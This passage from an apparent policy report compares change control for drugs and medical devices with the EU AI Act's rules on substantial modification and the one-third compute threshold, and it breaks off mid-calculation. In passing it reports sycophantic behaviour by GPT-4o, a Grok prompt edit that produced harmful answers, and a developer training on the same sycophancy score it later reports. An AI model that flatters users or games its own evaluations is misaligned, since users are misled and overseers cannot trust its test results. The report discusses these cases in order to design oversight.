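A company could also reserve human review for edits about listed subjects, such as elections, ethnic groups, suicide or sexual images, which would keep the number of reviews small. This rule would have caught the May edit, which concerned a political topic, but not the instruction to "tell it like it is", because an instruction about tone can affect answers on every listed subject without mentioning any of them.

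It would be better to apply the list to Grok's answers, using a short behavioural test like the one that could have caught GPT-4o's flattery. The company would ask a few hundred questions on the listed subjects, plus some ordinary ones, before a change to the prompt or its surrounding code went live. A person would review the change only if the answers had shifted from those of a fixed earlier version. Questions about baseball would have exposed the May edit. The July fault would have been harder to find because it depended on other people's posts, so the test would need to include threads full of extremist posts. Urgent repairs could go live first and be tested afterwards.

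These safeguards do not help much when the company wants the change. xAI put the "politically incorrect" line in its public prompt, and nothing suggests that the edit was unauthorised. A second employee would probably have approved it, and xAI might have considered a test showing blunter answers a success.

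## How drug and medical device regulators sort changes to approved products

Makers of drugs and medical devices often change a product after regulators have approved it, for example by switching a supplier or correcting software. Regulators in the United States and Europe allow many of these changes without prior approval, but the maker must assess each one and wait for approval of those that could do the most harm. By contrast, xAI did not need outside approval to rewrite Grok's instructions.

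### The American rule for drugs

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it also approves the formula, the production process, the quality tests and the label. The regulation 21 CFR 314.70 covers later changes to any of these. *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) gave the regulation its present structure, to carry out a 1997 statute. The company must tell the FDA about every change that the approval doesn't already allow.

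When and how it does so depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's "identity, strength, quality, purity, or potency", as far as these affect safety or effectiveness. The text in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, part of the government's online code of regulations, gives examples for each class:

| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
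| Substantial (major change) | Get approval before selling the changed drug | A different inactive ingredient; a new sterilisation method; a move from vial to syringe that may affect impurities |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA and wait at least 30 days | For protein drugs, a change of scale in the finishing steps that involves different equipment |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has singled out | Notify the FDA and start selling at once | An extra quality test; a stronger warning on the label |
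| Minimal (minor change) | Describe it in the next annual report | Less of an ingredient that only adds colour; replacement equipment of the same design; a code stamped on a tablet |

Regulators sort changes by their potential effect because a company has to classify a change before anyone knows its actual effect in patients. A new sterilisation method is a major change even if the drug turns out as sterile as before. The company must assess the effects of any manufacturing change before selling the drug made with it, and must include the test data even when it reports the change only in its annual report.

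The company sorts the change first, but the FDA can overrule the company. During the 30-day wait, the agency may reply that the change needs approval or that information is missing, and either reply stops distribution. If the agency rejects a change when the changed product is already on sale, it can order the company to stop selling that product.

The rule also lets a company strengthen a warning on a label on the day the FDA receives its notice, while most other changes to a label's content need approval first.

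### Comparing a product before and after a change

Many modern drugs are large proteins produced by living cells, and no two batches are exactly alike. A maker that changes the manufacturing process therefore has to show that the new product is "comparable" to the old one, since it can't show that they are identical. Regulators from the EU, Japan and the United States defined the term together through a body called ICH. Under FDA's *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), the American edition of the ICH guidance, the two products must be highly similar, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that the remaining differences will do no harm.

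The maker first works out everything the change might affect. It then chooses the relevant quality attributes, which are measurable properties such as the protein's structure, biological activity and impurities, and sets criteria for "highly similar" in advance. The tests it already runs on every batch are generally not enough, because they are designed to confirm routine quality rather than to describe the product fully. For some attributes, the guidance suggests using two methods based on different physical or biological principles, since one may detect a difference that the other misses.

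Next, the maker compares the old and new products. It may also store both under heat or other stress, because some differences appear only as a protein breaks down. A result inside the permitted limits may still need more study if it falls outside the range of past batches. The guidance recommends looking back over a series of changes for gradual "drift", and suggests using material from the main clinical trials as a reference.

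If the products are highly similar and the tests are sensitive enough, the maker needs no study in animals or patients. It can also accept a difference if it can justify why the difference should be harmless. Laboratory work is not enough in two situations. The available tests may be too crude to reveal a difference that matters, so the maker should consider better tests or new studies. Or the tests may reveal a difference that could be harmful. Further analysis is then unlikely to settle the question, so the maker should consider testing the product in animals or people. If the products differ too much to count as highly similar, they are not comparable and the guidance no longer applies.

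An improvement can also make the old and new versions of a product non-comparable. If the new version may be notably safer or more effective, the guidance advises the maker to consult the regulator, although the change may still be acceptable.

### The Eprex case

Epoetin alfa is a manufactured form of erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson's companies sold it outside the United States as Eprex, mainly for anaemia. Until 1998 it was stabilised with albumin, a protein from human blood. The company then replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like additive, in most countries where Eprex was sold, to remove a hypothetical risk of passing on infections.

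That year, cases of a rare disease, pure red cell aplasia, began to rise among kidney patients. The affected patients' immune systems produced antibodies against the drug that also neutralised their own erythropoietin, so their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells. Doctors had linked only three cases to epoetin in the decade after its introduction in 1989. By June 2004 Johnson & Johnson had recorded 217 cases. *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* (Boven, Stryker and colleagues, 2005), a study the company funded, attributed 206 of them to Eprex.

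Boven and colleagues blame an interaction between the new stabiliser and an old part of the syringe. Prefilled Eprex syringes had used uncoated rubber stoppers since 1994. The albumin version drew nothing detectable out of the rubber, but polysorbate 80 dissolved compounds from it, and in mice these compounds strengthened immune reactions to another protein. From 2001 some syringes had coated stoppers, which allowed a comparison among patients who injected the drug under the skin:

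- With uncoated stoppers, there were 142 cases in 308,232 patient-years between 2001 and 2003, or 4.61 per 10,000.
- With coated stoppers, there was one case in 38,608 patient-years, or 0.26 per 10,000. At the uncoated rate there would have been about 18.

The first rate is 17 times the second, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (3 to 707) because the coated group had only one case. Among patients given the polysorbate version from vials, which have no syringe stopper, only one case occurred in 71,630 patient-years. This suggests that the stabiliser alone was not enough to cause the disease.

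Coated stoppers arrived while hospitals were also taking other precautions, which weakens the comparison. These included more careful cold storage and, for kidney patients, a switch to injection into a vein, a route by which no Eprex patient had developed the disease. *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy* (Bennett, Luminari and colleagues, 2004) found that the rate fell by 83% worldwide after measures to improve storage, handling and administration. Part of that fall could support a rival explanation, described in *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* (2020), that the version without albumin was less stable when warm.

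Researchers also suggested that the drug had become trapped in micelles, tiny clusters of polysorbate molecules. *Interaction of Polysorbate 80 with Erythropoietin* (2005) reported controlled measurements that contradicted this, but supporters kept defending the idea. In 2010, *Trace Levels of Innate Immune Response Modulating Impurities* still called the precise combination of factors unresolved. The stopper explanation has the best evidence because it accounts for both the timing and the low rates with coated syringes and vials.

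The American rule did not govern these sales, but it would have classed the new stabiliser as a major change. Regulators reviewing the change in advance might still have missed the fault. When the company later investigated the production process and the filled syringes, it found no irregularity that could explain the cases until it used an experimental form of chromatography, which separates a mixture into its components. This revealed unexpected extra substances. A trial would have needed about 6,500 patient-years for a 95% chance of including even one case at the 2001–2003 rate.

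Trials sometimes catch such a fault. *Evaluation of the safety and immunogenicity of subcutaneous HX575 epoetin alfa* describes a trial of another company's epoetin that ended early after two patients developed neutralising antibodies. The suspected cause was tungsten left over from syringe manufacturing, which had made the protein clump in a small number of syringes from two batches. A laboratory testing other syringes from those batches could have found nothing wrong.

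### The FDA's questions about device software

Software has no purity or potency to measure, so the rules for devices start from what could happen to the patient. Many devices enter the American market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks the safety and effectiveness test into questions:

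1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the maker records it and probably needs no submission.
2. Does it only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Again, a record is usually enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or require a new or different safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
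4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k). If not, it files its reasoning and goes ahead.

The FDA's worked examples show that how a maker must assess a software fix can depend on the written specification. In two of them, a laboratory analyser mixes new data about its test chemicals with old data. In one, the programmers failed to follow a correct specification, so the maker only has to document the fix. In the other, the specification was badly worded, so the fix changes it and the maker must go on to answer the questions about risk.

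In another example, a surgical robot stops if its instrument moves too far after a fault. The maker widens the permitted movement to reduce false alarms and concludes from its own analysis that the new limit is safe. The maker must still submit a new 510(k) because it has changed a safeguard against serious injury.

If a device maker concludes that a change could have a significant effect, it must submit a new 510(k) even if the test results are good. If it decides not to submit one and a test then gives an unexpected result, it must reconsider. The FDA counts improvements as significant effects too, so a change intended to make a device much safer probably needs a new 510(k). The probability of a software failure often can't be measured, so the maker may have to judge the risk by its severity alone.

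Under the guidance, the maker must also compare each changed version of the software with the device in its most recently cleared 510(k), rather than with the previous version. Several small changes can therefore require a submission together even if none would alone. The next submission must also describe earlier changes that did not need their own, if the original submission would have covered the same details.

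### The European flowchart

The EU has a similar test for a narrower group of devices. *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), from MDCG, a group of national regulators, covers devices certified under the EU's old directives. These devices can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their type, if their design and intended purpose have not changed significantly since May 2021. After a significant change, the maker needs certification under the newer, stricter regulation.

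The software flowchart has five questions, and a "yes" to any of them makes the change significant. They concern:

- a new or major change to the operating system or another component
- a change to the architecture, database structure or an algorithm
- an automatic control loop that replaces something the user had to enter
- a new interface, medical feature, data connection or way of presenting data
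- a worse balance of benefit and risk

The guidance also lists examples. Bug fixes, security updates and faster response times are not significant as long as they do not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. A switch from keyboard to touchscreen is significant, as is a wireless link to a glucose monitor. The lists sometimes conflict with the flowchart. The flowchart treats any change of algorithm as significant, but the list of minor changes includes an algorithm change that does not alter diagnosis or treatment. A company that retrains a diagnostic model could therefore reach different answers depending on whether it uses the flowchart or the list.

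MDCG makes it easier to limit a device than to extend it. Removing a use or restricting the group of patients does not count as a significant change, while adding a disease or letting untrained people operate the device does. Corrective actions that a national authority has assessed and accepted are also exempt. The maker must document why a change is not significant. Because a significant change requires a full new certification, the maker has a strong incentive to conclude that a change is not significant, and may also leave old software unimproved.

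### Changes approved in advance

A maker can also ask the regulator to approve a kind of change before making it. Under the American drug rule, a company may submit a protocol that sets the tests and required results for a type of manufacturing change. Once the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may move to a lighter class. For AI-enabled devices, a predetermined change control plan similarly lets makers release the updates it covers without a new submission for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for changes assessed in advance. These plans suit changes a maker expects to repeat, such as retraining on newer data of the same kind, but help little with unforeseen changes.

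### The five example changes under the device rules

A general-purpose chat product is not normally a medical device, so these rules would not apply to the five example changes. But they could apply if the same model answered patients' questions about their medicines inside a device with 510(k) clearance.

The later checkpoint would probably need a new submission if the developer released it to make the medical answers significantly better. Otherwise, the need for one would depend on whether the extra training could significantly affect the answers' accuracy. The reinforcement-learning stage would probably need a submission, because it rewards answers that users like and could make the model agree with a patient who wants to stop taking a medicine. The amount of computing used in training would not matter in either case.

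The insurer would be offering an altered device under its own brand, so it would probably need its own 510(k), even if the fine-tuning was minor. It would also be less able than the original developer to compare the two versions, because it might have only its own tests. The ICH guidance on comparability assumes a single manufacturer with results for both the old and the new product.

The rule would cover the prompt edit, since the FDA defines software as the electronic instructions that control a device's actions or output. One sentence about political opinions would probably need only a record, because it has little to do with medicines, but a sentence of the same length telling the model to give its own opinion on disputed treatments would probably need a submission.

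A successor model released under the old name would almost certainly need a new review. Under the FDA's guidance, even a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may be enough to require one, even if the performance claims stay the same. For one type of drug application, the law is firmer and bars a company from using a supplement to cover a drug with a different active ingredient.

### What AI regulators could borrow

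Sorting changes into classes would answer an objection raised in both the GPT-4o and Grok cases, that outside approval would delay urgent repairs. OpenAI's prompt edit against flattery resembles a stronger warning on a drug label. The company could have notified a regulator and made the edit the same night, while a new reward signal based on users' ratings would have waited for a fuller review. Good intentions alone should not qualify a change for the fast route. Johnson & Johnson changed the stabiliser in Eprex as a precaution, and a developer might introduce a harmful change for equally good reasons. The drug rule deals with this by naming the kinds of change that can go ahead at once and letting the regulator stop them.

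The duty to assess and record every change would also transfer well to AI models. If a developer logged each change with its test results, a regulator could check whether the developer had classified the change correctly.

A fixed baseline is easier to keep for an AI model than for a drug. Batches of a protein drug vary and decay, so its maker may have no fresh sample of what patients took in the original trials. An AI developer can save the reviewed model's weights, prompt and surrounding software, then run the old and new versions on the same questions years later.

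### Where the comparison fails

Protein chemists know from long experience which properties to measure, and for many products they know how those properties relate to safety. AI developers have no agreed list of properties to measure for a general-purpose model, and OpenAI's list in April 2025 did not include sycophancy. Under the comparability guidance, a maker should consider clinical studies when its measurements cannot rule out harm. If AI regulators copied that rule, many retrained models would need a trial on users, which can mislead if it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's A/B test did.

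The device questions avoid some of this difficulty because they start from possible injuries, but they depend on a known intended use. General-purpose systems usually lack one, and new features can make their uses even harder to predict. CERRE gives the example of a chat system whose provider adds planning and the ability to use outside tools. Such a system might start contributing to hiring decisions without anyone having chosen to use it for that. A regulator could still give the developer a short list of serious harms to check after each change, as a device maker checks those in its risk file, but the list would never cover every use.

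AI products also change much faster than drugs. A drug maker may need months to produce new batches and study how they age, so a 30-day wait adds little. A developer could edit a prompt like Grok's several more times in that period. Because developers can run thousands of test questions in hours, a regulator could shorten the wait for AI. Even then, most changes would have to go only into the developer's own log, with outside review limited to those that affect the listed harms or shift the test results.

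Measurement is less reliable for AI. A developer can train a model on the same kind of score that it later reports, as OpenAI did for sycophancy in GPT-5, whereas a protein weighs the same whether or not its maker has seen the test. A model's answers also vary by chance, so a developer needs statistics to tell a real change from noise.

The ICH advice to measure the same property in two different ways would help in reviewing updated AI models. When OpenAI's two kinds of test disagreed about its August 2026 update, the company released the model and left the disagreement to be resolved later. A drug maker that could not explain a similar conflict, or rule out harm, would be expected to study it before selling the product.

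Some harms, like the Eprex cases, will be too rare for any test before release to detect. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million users, a fault that seriously affected one user in ten million each week would have harmed 50 people a week. To trace such harms to a change, investigators need to know which version each person used. Boven and colleagues linked 182 Eprex cases to uncoated syringes, but in 46 of them they had to assume the patient had used a syringe because of what was on sale in that country. A ChatGPT user would find it even harder to identify the version responsible if OpenAI had replaced the model without changing its name.

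## The EU AI Act's substantial-modification rule for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act applies the logic of product safety law to AI. A company that sells a "high-risk" AI system must first show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must show it again after a "substantial modification". The rule covers the whole system, including its prompts, settings and filters, so it can apply even when nobody has retrained a model. The rule doesn't bind anyone yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

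There are two kinds of high-risk system. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. Others have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust enough. The provider demonstrates all this through the conformity assessment.

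### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

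The timing can be unclear because companies test new versions on real users. Suppose a vendor sends one in twenty job applications to a new version of its hiring tool, much as OpenAI tested GPT-4o updates on a small share of ChatGPT users. CERRE notes that the vendor could call this research on an unreleased version, which the Act generally exempts, or a change to the tool already on sale. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems this way, which require a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor that did not follow these rules would have a weak case that its test was research, since the new version would already be ranking real applicants.

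The word "affects" is harder to interpret. If it meant only that the system no longer meets a requirement, the rule would add little, because a provider may not sell a non-compliant system anyway. If it covered any difference in how well the system meets a requirement, nearly every retraining would count, even one that made the tool fairer. CERRE suggests a middle reading that would count changes that significantly affect performance, bias, robustness or interpretability, and new functions that bring new or greater risks. The Act gives no figures for any of these.

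### A new assessment and sometimes a new provider

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, as if the system were new. For most uses listed in Annex III, this assessment does not require outside approval. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law called the Digital Omnibus, notes that outside assessors currently handle only the biometric systems on that list. The vendor of a hiring tool therefore judges whether its own change is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment itself. National authorities can check its work later.

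If someone other than the provider makes the substantial modification, Article 25 makes that person or company the new provider, with all of a provider's duties. The same happens when someone gives a high-risk purpose to an AI system that was not high-risk. CERRE describes a company that sends CVs to a general-purpose chat system with a carefully written prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system even though it has not altered the chat system.

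The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system as its provider, but it must help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this help includes, where relevant, handing over enough technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The Omnibus also added fines for breaching these duties. The duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE found no direct duty on the company making the change to tell the original provider, so the original provider might never learn that a customer has taken over its role.

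Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, a hiring tool could keep adjusting to recruiters' feedback as long as its performance stayed within the limits the provider had assessed. The words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23) extend a similar exemption to systems that do not learn in use, but the Act is less clear about how detailed the plan must be.

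### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

The idea comes from EU product law. The Blue Guide, a non-binding Commission notice from 2022, explains how to apply that law. According to CERRE's summary, it treats a modified product as new if:

- the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased
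- someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service

All three conditions must hold. The AI Act's wording is stricter in one respect, because a new purpose is enough even without a new hazard. Under the Blue Guide, a maker does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect, and it can treat software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. If the same approach applies to AI, a vendor that adds a new data source to its hiring tool could reuse old test results for the parts that the new data does not affect. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will make a similar definition of substantial modification legally binding.

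The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, has a definition of substantial modification with the same structure as the AI Act's. A change counts if it affects compliance or modifies the assessed purpose. The Commission's draft guidance on that law focuses on whether a software update brings new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include whether the update makes new kinds of attack possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

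If the Commission reads "affects" the same way in the AI Act, an update that only makes a system safer would not need a new assessment. This would be more lenient than the American device rule, which also counts significant improvements. CERRE acknowledges that the cybersecurity factors are of limited use for AI. A test designed for security risks would miss retraining that makes a hiring tool less accurate for older applicants, because that change gives hackers no new way in.

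### The hiring tool and its variants

In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a hiring tool from a vendor that assessed it for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the main version, the retailer's personnel department starts using the tool to judge existing employees for promotion. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which were not used in the original training or validation, and adds a function that analyses video recordings. CERRE thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover them, because the purpose has changed and the new data and functions may affect performance and risk. The retailer would then become the provider.

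Each variant changes one thing, and CERRE leaves most of them open. In one, the retailer uses the tool only for outside applicants, but for every job it advertises. The software and the general category, recruitment, stay the same. CERRE considers it ambiguous whether expanding a purpose within one listed category is enough to require a new assessment. The Act's wording favours one, because the new purpose is compared with the purpose the provider assessed, not with the broader listed category. The tool may rank accountants badly even if it ranks shelf stackers well, and nobody has tested this.

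In another variant, the personnel department regularly retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. If the vendor planned the retraining and set limits on those shifts, the retailer can stay within the exemption. Without such a plan, whether the retraining counts as a substantial modification depends on how large a shift has to be before it "affects" compliance. The tool may also learn to repeat its earlier mistakes if the new data include its own past shortlists.

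The personnel department could also change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, using a settings page that the vendor provides. The vendor built those settings, so it would struggle to claim that it did not foresee the change. But it may have foreseen that customers would change the settings without assessing every value they could choose. If the vendor tested cut-offs that admit between 10% and 30% of applicants, a retailer that admits 60% has gone outside the assessed range. The vendor could prevent this by limiting the settings to the range it tested.

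In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's predictive accuracy. This looks like a substantial modification unless the vendor can show that it planned for the replacement in the initial assessment. The vendor could not have known then how a future model would perform, but it could have specified the tests that any replacement must pass. The exemption for systems that continue to learn fits poorly, because the change comes from replacing the old model rather than from anything that model learned.

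### When one update affects another system

CERRE's hospital example involves four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a surgical patient's risk of major complications or of dying within 30 days. System B takes that estimate into account when suggesting how much anaesthetic to give. On the ward, System C uses the risk estimate to set alarms, with tight limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that staff get fewer false alarms. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

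A's vendor then recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Suppose A used to overestimate their risk. Their scores now fall, so C loosens their alarms. If C's vendor chose the alarm limits using A's old scores, C may now miss deteriorating patients that it would have caught before. D may then treat those patients' beds as available too soon.

Neither vendor would have to reassess its own system. The hospital could treat all four as one large system, but each conformity assessment covered only one of them. Making the hospital the provider of the combination would also make it responsible for software it did not write and may not be able to inspect.

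A more practical remedy would be to have A's vendor warn the hospital before each recalibration, and to run C on past patients with the new scores before the update goes live. The Act could support this through its requirements that providers of high-risk systems have written agreements with their component suppliers and monitor their systems after sale. But CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of changes.

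### How companies might avoid a reassessment

A vendor can reduce the number of later assessments by making the first one broad. If the documents for its hiring tool already cover every type of job, annual retraining and a change of underlying model, few later changes will be unforeseen. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. A broad assessment can be a good choice if the vendor has tested the tool for every type of job, because it has then done the work earlier. But a vendor could also list future changes without testing for them. The Commission could prevent this by recognising a planned change only if the provider has set the tests and required results in advance, as the American drug rule does for manufacturing changes.

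A narrow assessment can also benefit a vendor. If the documents cover only entry-level shop jobs, a customer that uses the tool to recruit managers may become the provider and have to pay for the new assessment. Small employers are poorly placed to carry out such an assessment, and many might not realise they have become providers.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. Customers therefore have good reason to avoid becoming providers, for example by prompting a hiring tool instead of fine-tuning it. The argument that prompting is not modification is most plausible when the tool's purpose stays the same. It should fail when prompts give a general chat system a listed high-risk purpose, as in CERRE's CV example, where the company became a provider without training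 anything. It could also fail for a tool that is already high-risk, because CERRE's list of changes that might affect compliance includes new system prompts that unlock new capabilities.

A provider can update its system without considering whether the modification is substantial if it has decided that the system is not high-risk. The Act allows providers to decide this for some systems listed in Annex III, including those that only do preparatory work for a human decision. The provider must document its reasoning, and its decision stands unless an authority disagrees and requires corrections.

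### Systems already on the market

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list, such as the hiring tool, and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the hospital's medical devices. It did not change the substantial-modification rule in Article 43(4).

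Article 111 sets a separate test for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start. These systems only have to comply if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. In the original Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the cut-off was 2 August 2026. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* predicted in June 2026 that this date would stay, which would have denied the exemption to any system launched between then and the delayed start of the high-risk rules. The final Omnibus instead tied the cut-off to the start of those rules, so a hiring tool launched in November 2027 can qualify for the exemption.

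The exemption covers a whole product line, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy of a system before the cut-off can keep selling the same "type and model" afterwards, provided the design stays unchanged. "Model" here means a product model, as in a model of car. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

A recital in the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the two tests cannot work in exactly the same way, because an older system may never have had a conformity assessment to record what its provider foresaw. The natural baseline is the system's design on the cut-off date. Vendors would be wise to save a full copy of the system as it stood on that date, including the weights, prompts and settings, in case they later have to prove that a change was minor.

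The exemption gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged, as the European transitional rule for medical devices does. This could keep flawed hiring tools on sale for years. However, a vendor that rents its underlying model from another company may not be able to freeze its design for long. If the model's developer withdraws the old version in 2028, the vendor will have to switch to a new one, and it would be difficult to argue that the tool's design is unchanged. The tool would then need its first conformity assessment.

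### The missing guidelines

In December 2025 the Commission promised several sets of AI Act guidelines for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. The guidelines on substantial modification do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. CERRE was still waiting for them in June, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a November update, lists other developments under the Act but no such guidelines.

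Related work is also late or unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. The Commission released the draft on 19 May after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment has its own re-review rule, which requires the organisation using the system to update any information that becomes outdated.

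Technical standards could help define what it means to "affect" compliance, for example by specifying how to measure accuracy. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as the European medical device guidance does. It also wants them to cover changes to the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the people and organisations responsible for oversight. For changes of purpose, it asks the Commission to say how far a provider can expand a use within one listed category. Other proposals would clarify when testing on real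 users counts as a release, what companies must tell each other about modifications, and how to treat general-purpose and agentic systems that have no assessed purpose. CERRE also asks the Commission to align the AI Act's terms with those in other product laws.

CERRE would normally leave routine updates outside the rule, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. But it suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Such a check would be especially useful because Article 3(23) does not specify a baseline for measuring a change's effect. The guidelines could solve most of this problem without a separate procedure by making the originally assessed version the baseline.

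The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although its author, Daniel Schnurr, takes sole responsibility for it. Technology companies that often update their products would benefit from a light rule, so the advice to exempt routine updates deserves some caution. The periodic check, however, would give such companies more work.

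### The five example changes under the rule

If the developer's chat product, like most, has never had a conformity assessment, none of the five changes would be a substantial modification. But the Commission's draft classification guidelines could bring many chat products under the high-risk rules. According to Slaughter and May, a product that its provider presents as broadly applicable would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. If the product counted as high-risk, the developer would need an initial conformity assessment, and the substantial-modification rule would apply to later changes.

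The rule is easier to apply if the same model is part of CERRE's hiring tool and the vendor has already completed an assessment. The later checkpoint would need a new assessment if it significantly changed how the tool ranked applicants and the vendor had not planned for that change. The extra 10^25 FLOP of training would not by itself require one.

The insurer's fine-tuned model would fall outside the rule as long as it only answered customers' ordinary questions. If the insurer used it to set prices for life or health insurance, which is a listed purpose, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system, whether it had fine-tuned the model or only written a prompt. The EU uses a separate test, based on a compute threshold, for whether fine-tuning also makes the insurer the provider of a general-purpose model.

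The reinforcement-learning stage would be a strong candidate for reassessment, because training on users' ratings could make the model agree more readily with a recruiter's first impression of an applicant. That would weaken the human oversight that the Act requires. The vendor could check for this by giving the old and new versions of the model the same CVs with different recruiter comments.

The prompt edit would probably not affect the ranking of most applicants. But some CVs mention work for a political party or campaign, and a model told to give its own political opinions might start to judge those applicants by their views. If tests showed this, the edit could be a substantial modification even though it used no training compute. An edit telling the tool to mark down gaps in employment would be a clearer case, because it could disadvantage many parents.

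A new model under the old name would be the most likely of the five to need a new assessment, as in CERRE's variant where the vendor swaps the model. Here, however, the developer makes the swap, and the vendor may not know about it. The vendor would still be responsible for the hiring tool, so its written agreement with the developer should require advance notice and continued access to the old version while the vendor tests the new one.

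## The EU's one-third compute threshold for companies that modify another's model

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems that companies build with them. The provider of such a model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. According to a recital in the Act, a company can fine-tune someone else's model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be before that company becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out the current test.

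### The criterion and the reasons for it

A downstream modifier is a company that changes another provider's general-purpose model without acting on that provider's behalf. The Commission treats it as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that it used more than a third as much compute as training the original model. This criterion is in paragraph 60 of the official text, though some copies number it 63.

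The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission will still look at individual cases. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In a Q&A, the Commission presents the threshold more firmly, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed it. A company that transformed a model with very little compute could cite the Q&A in its defence, though it would still have made a significant change under the guidelines.

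The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model so much that regulators and business customers may need new documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change that risk. The guidelines do not base the one-third figure on any experiment.

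The threshold is a share of the original compute because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. Companies that modify larger models would therefore reach a fixed FLOP threshold with less new text. If the number of parameters stays the same, a modifier exceeds the one-third threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

The one-third threshold treats large and small models equally, but it allows more additional training on models that were originally trained on more data. The guidelines' annex describes one model trained on 36 trillion tokens and a larger one trained on 12 trillion. A company could train the first on another 11 trillion tokens without becoming a provider, but training the second on another 5 trillion would make it one.

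### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

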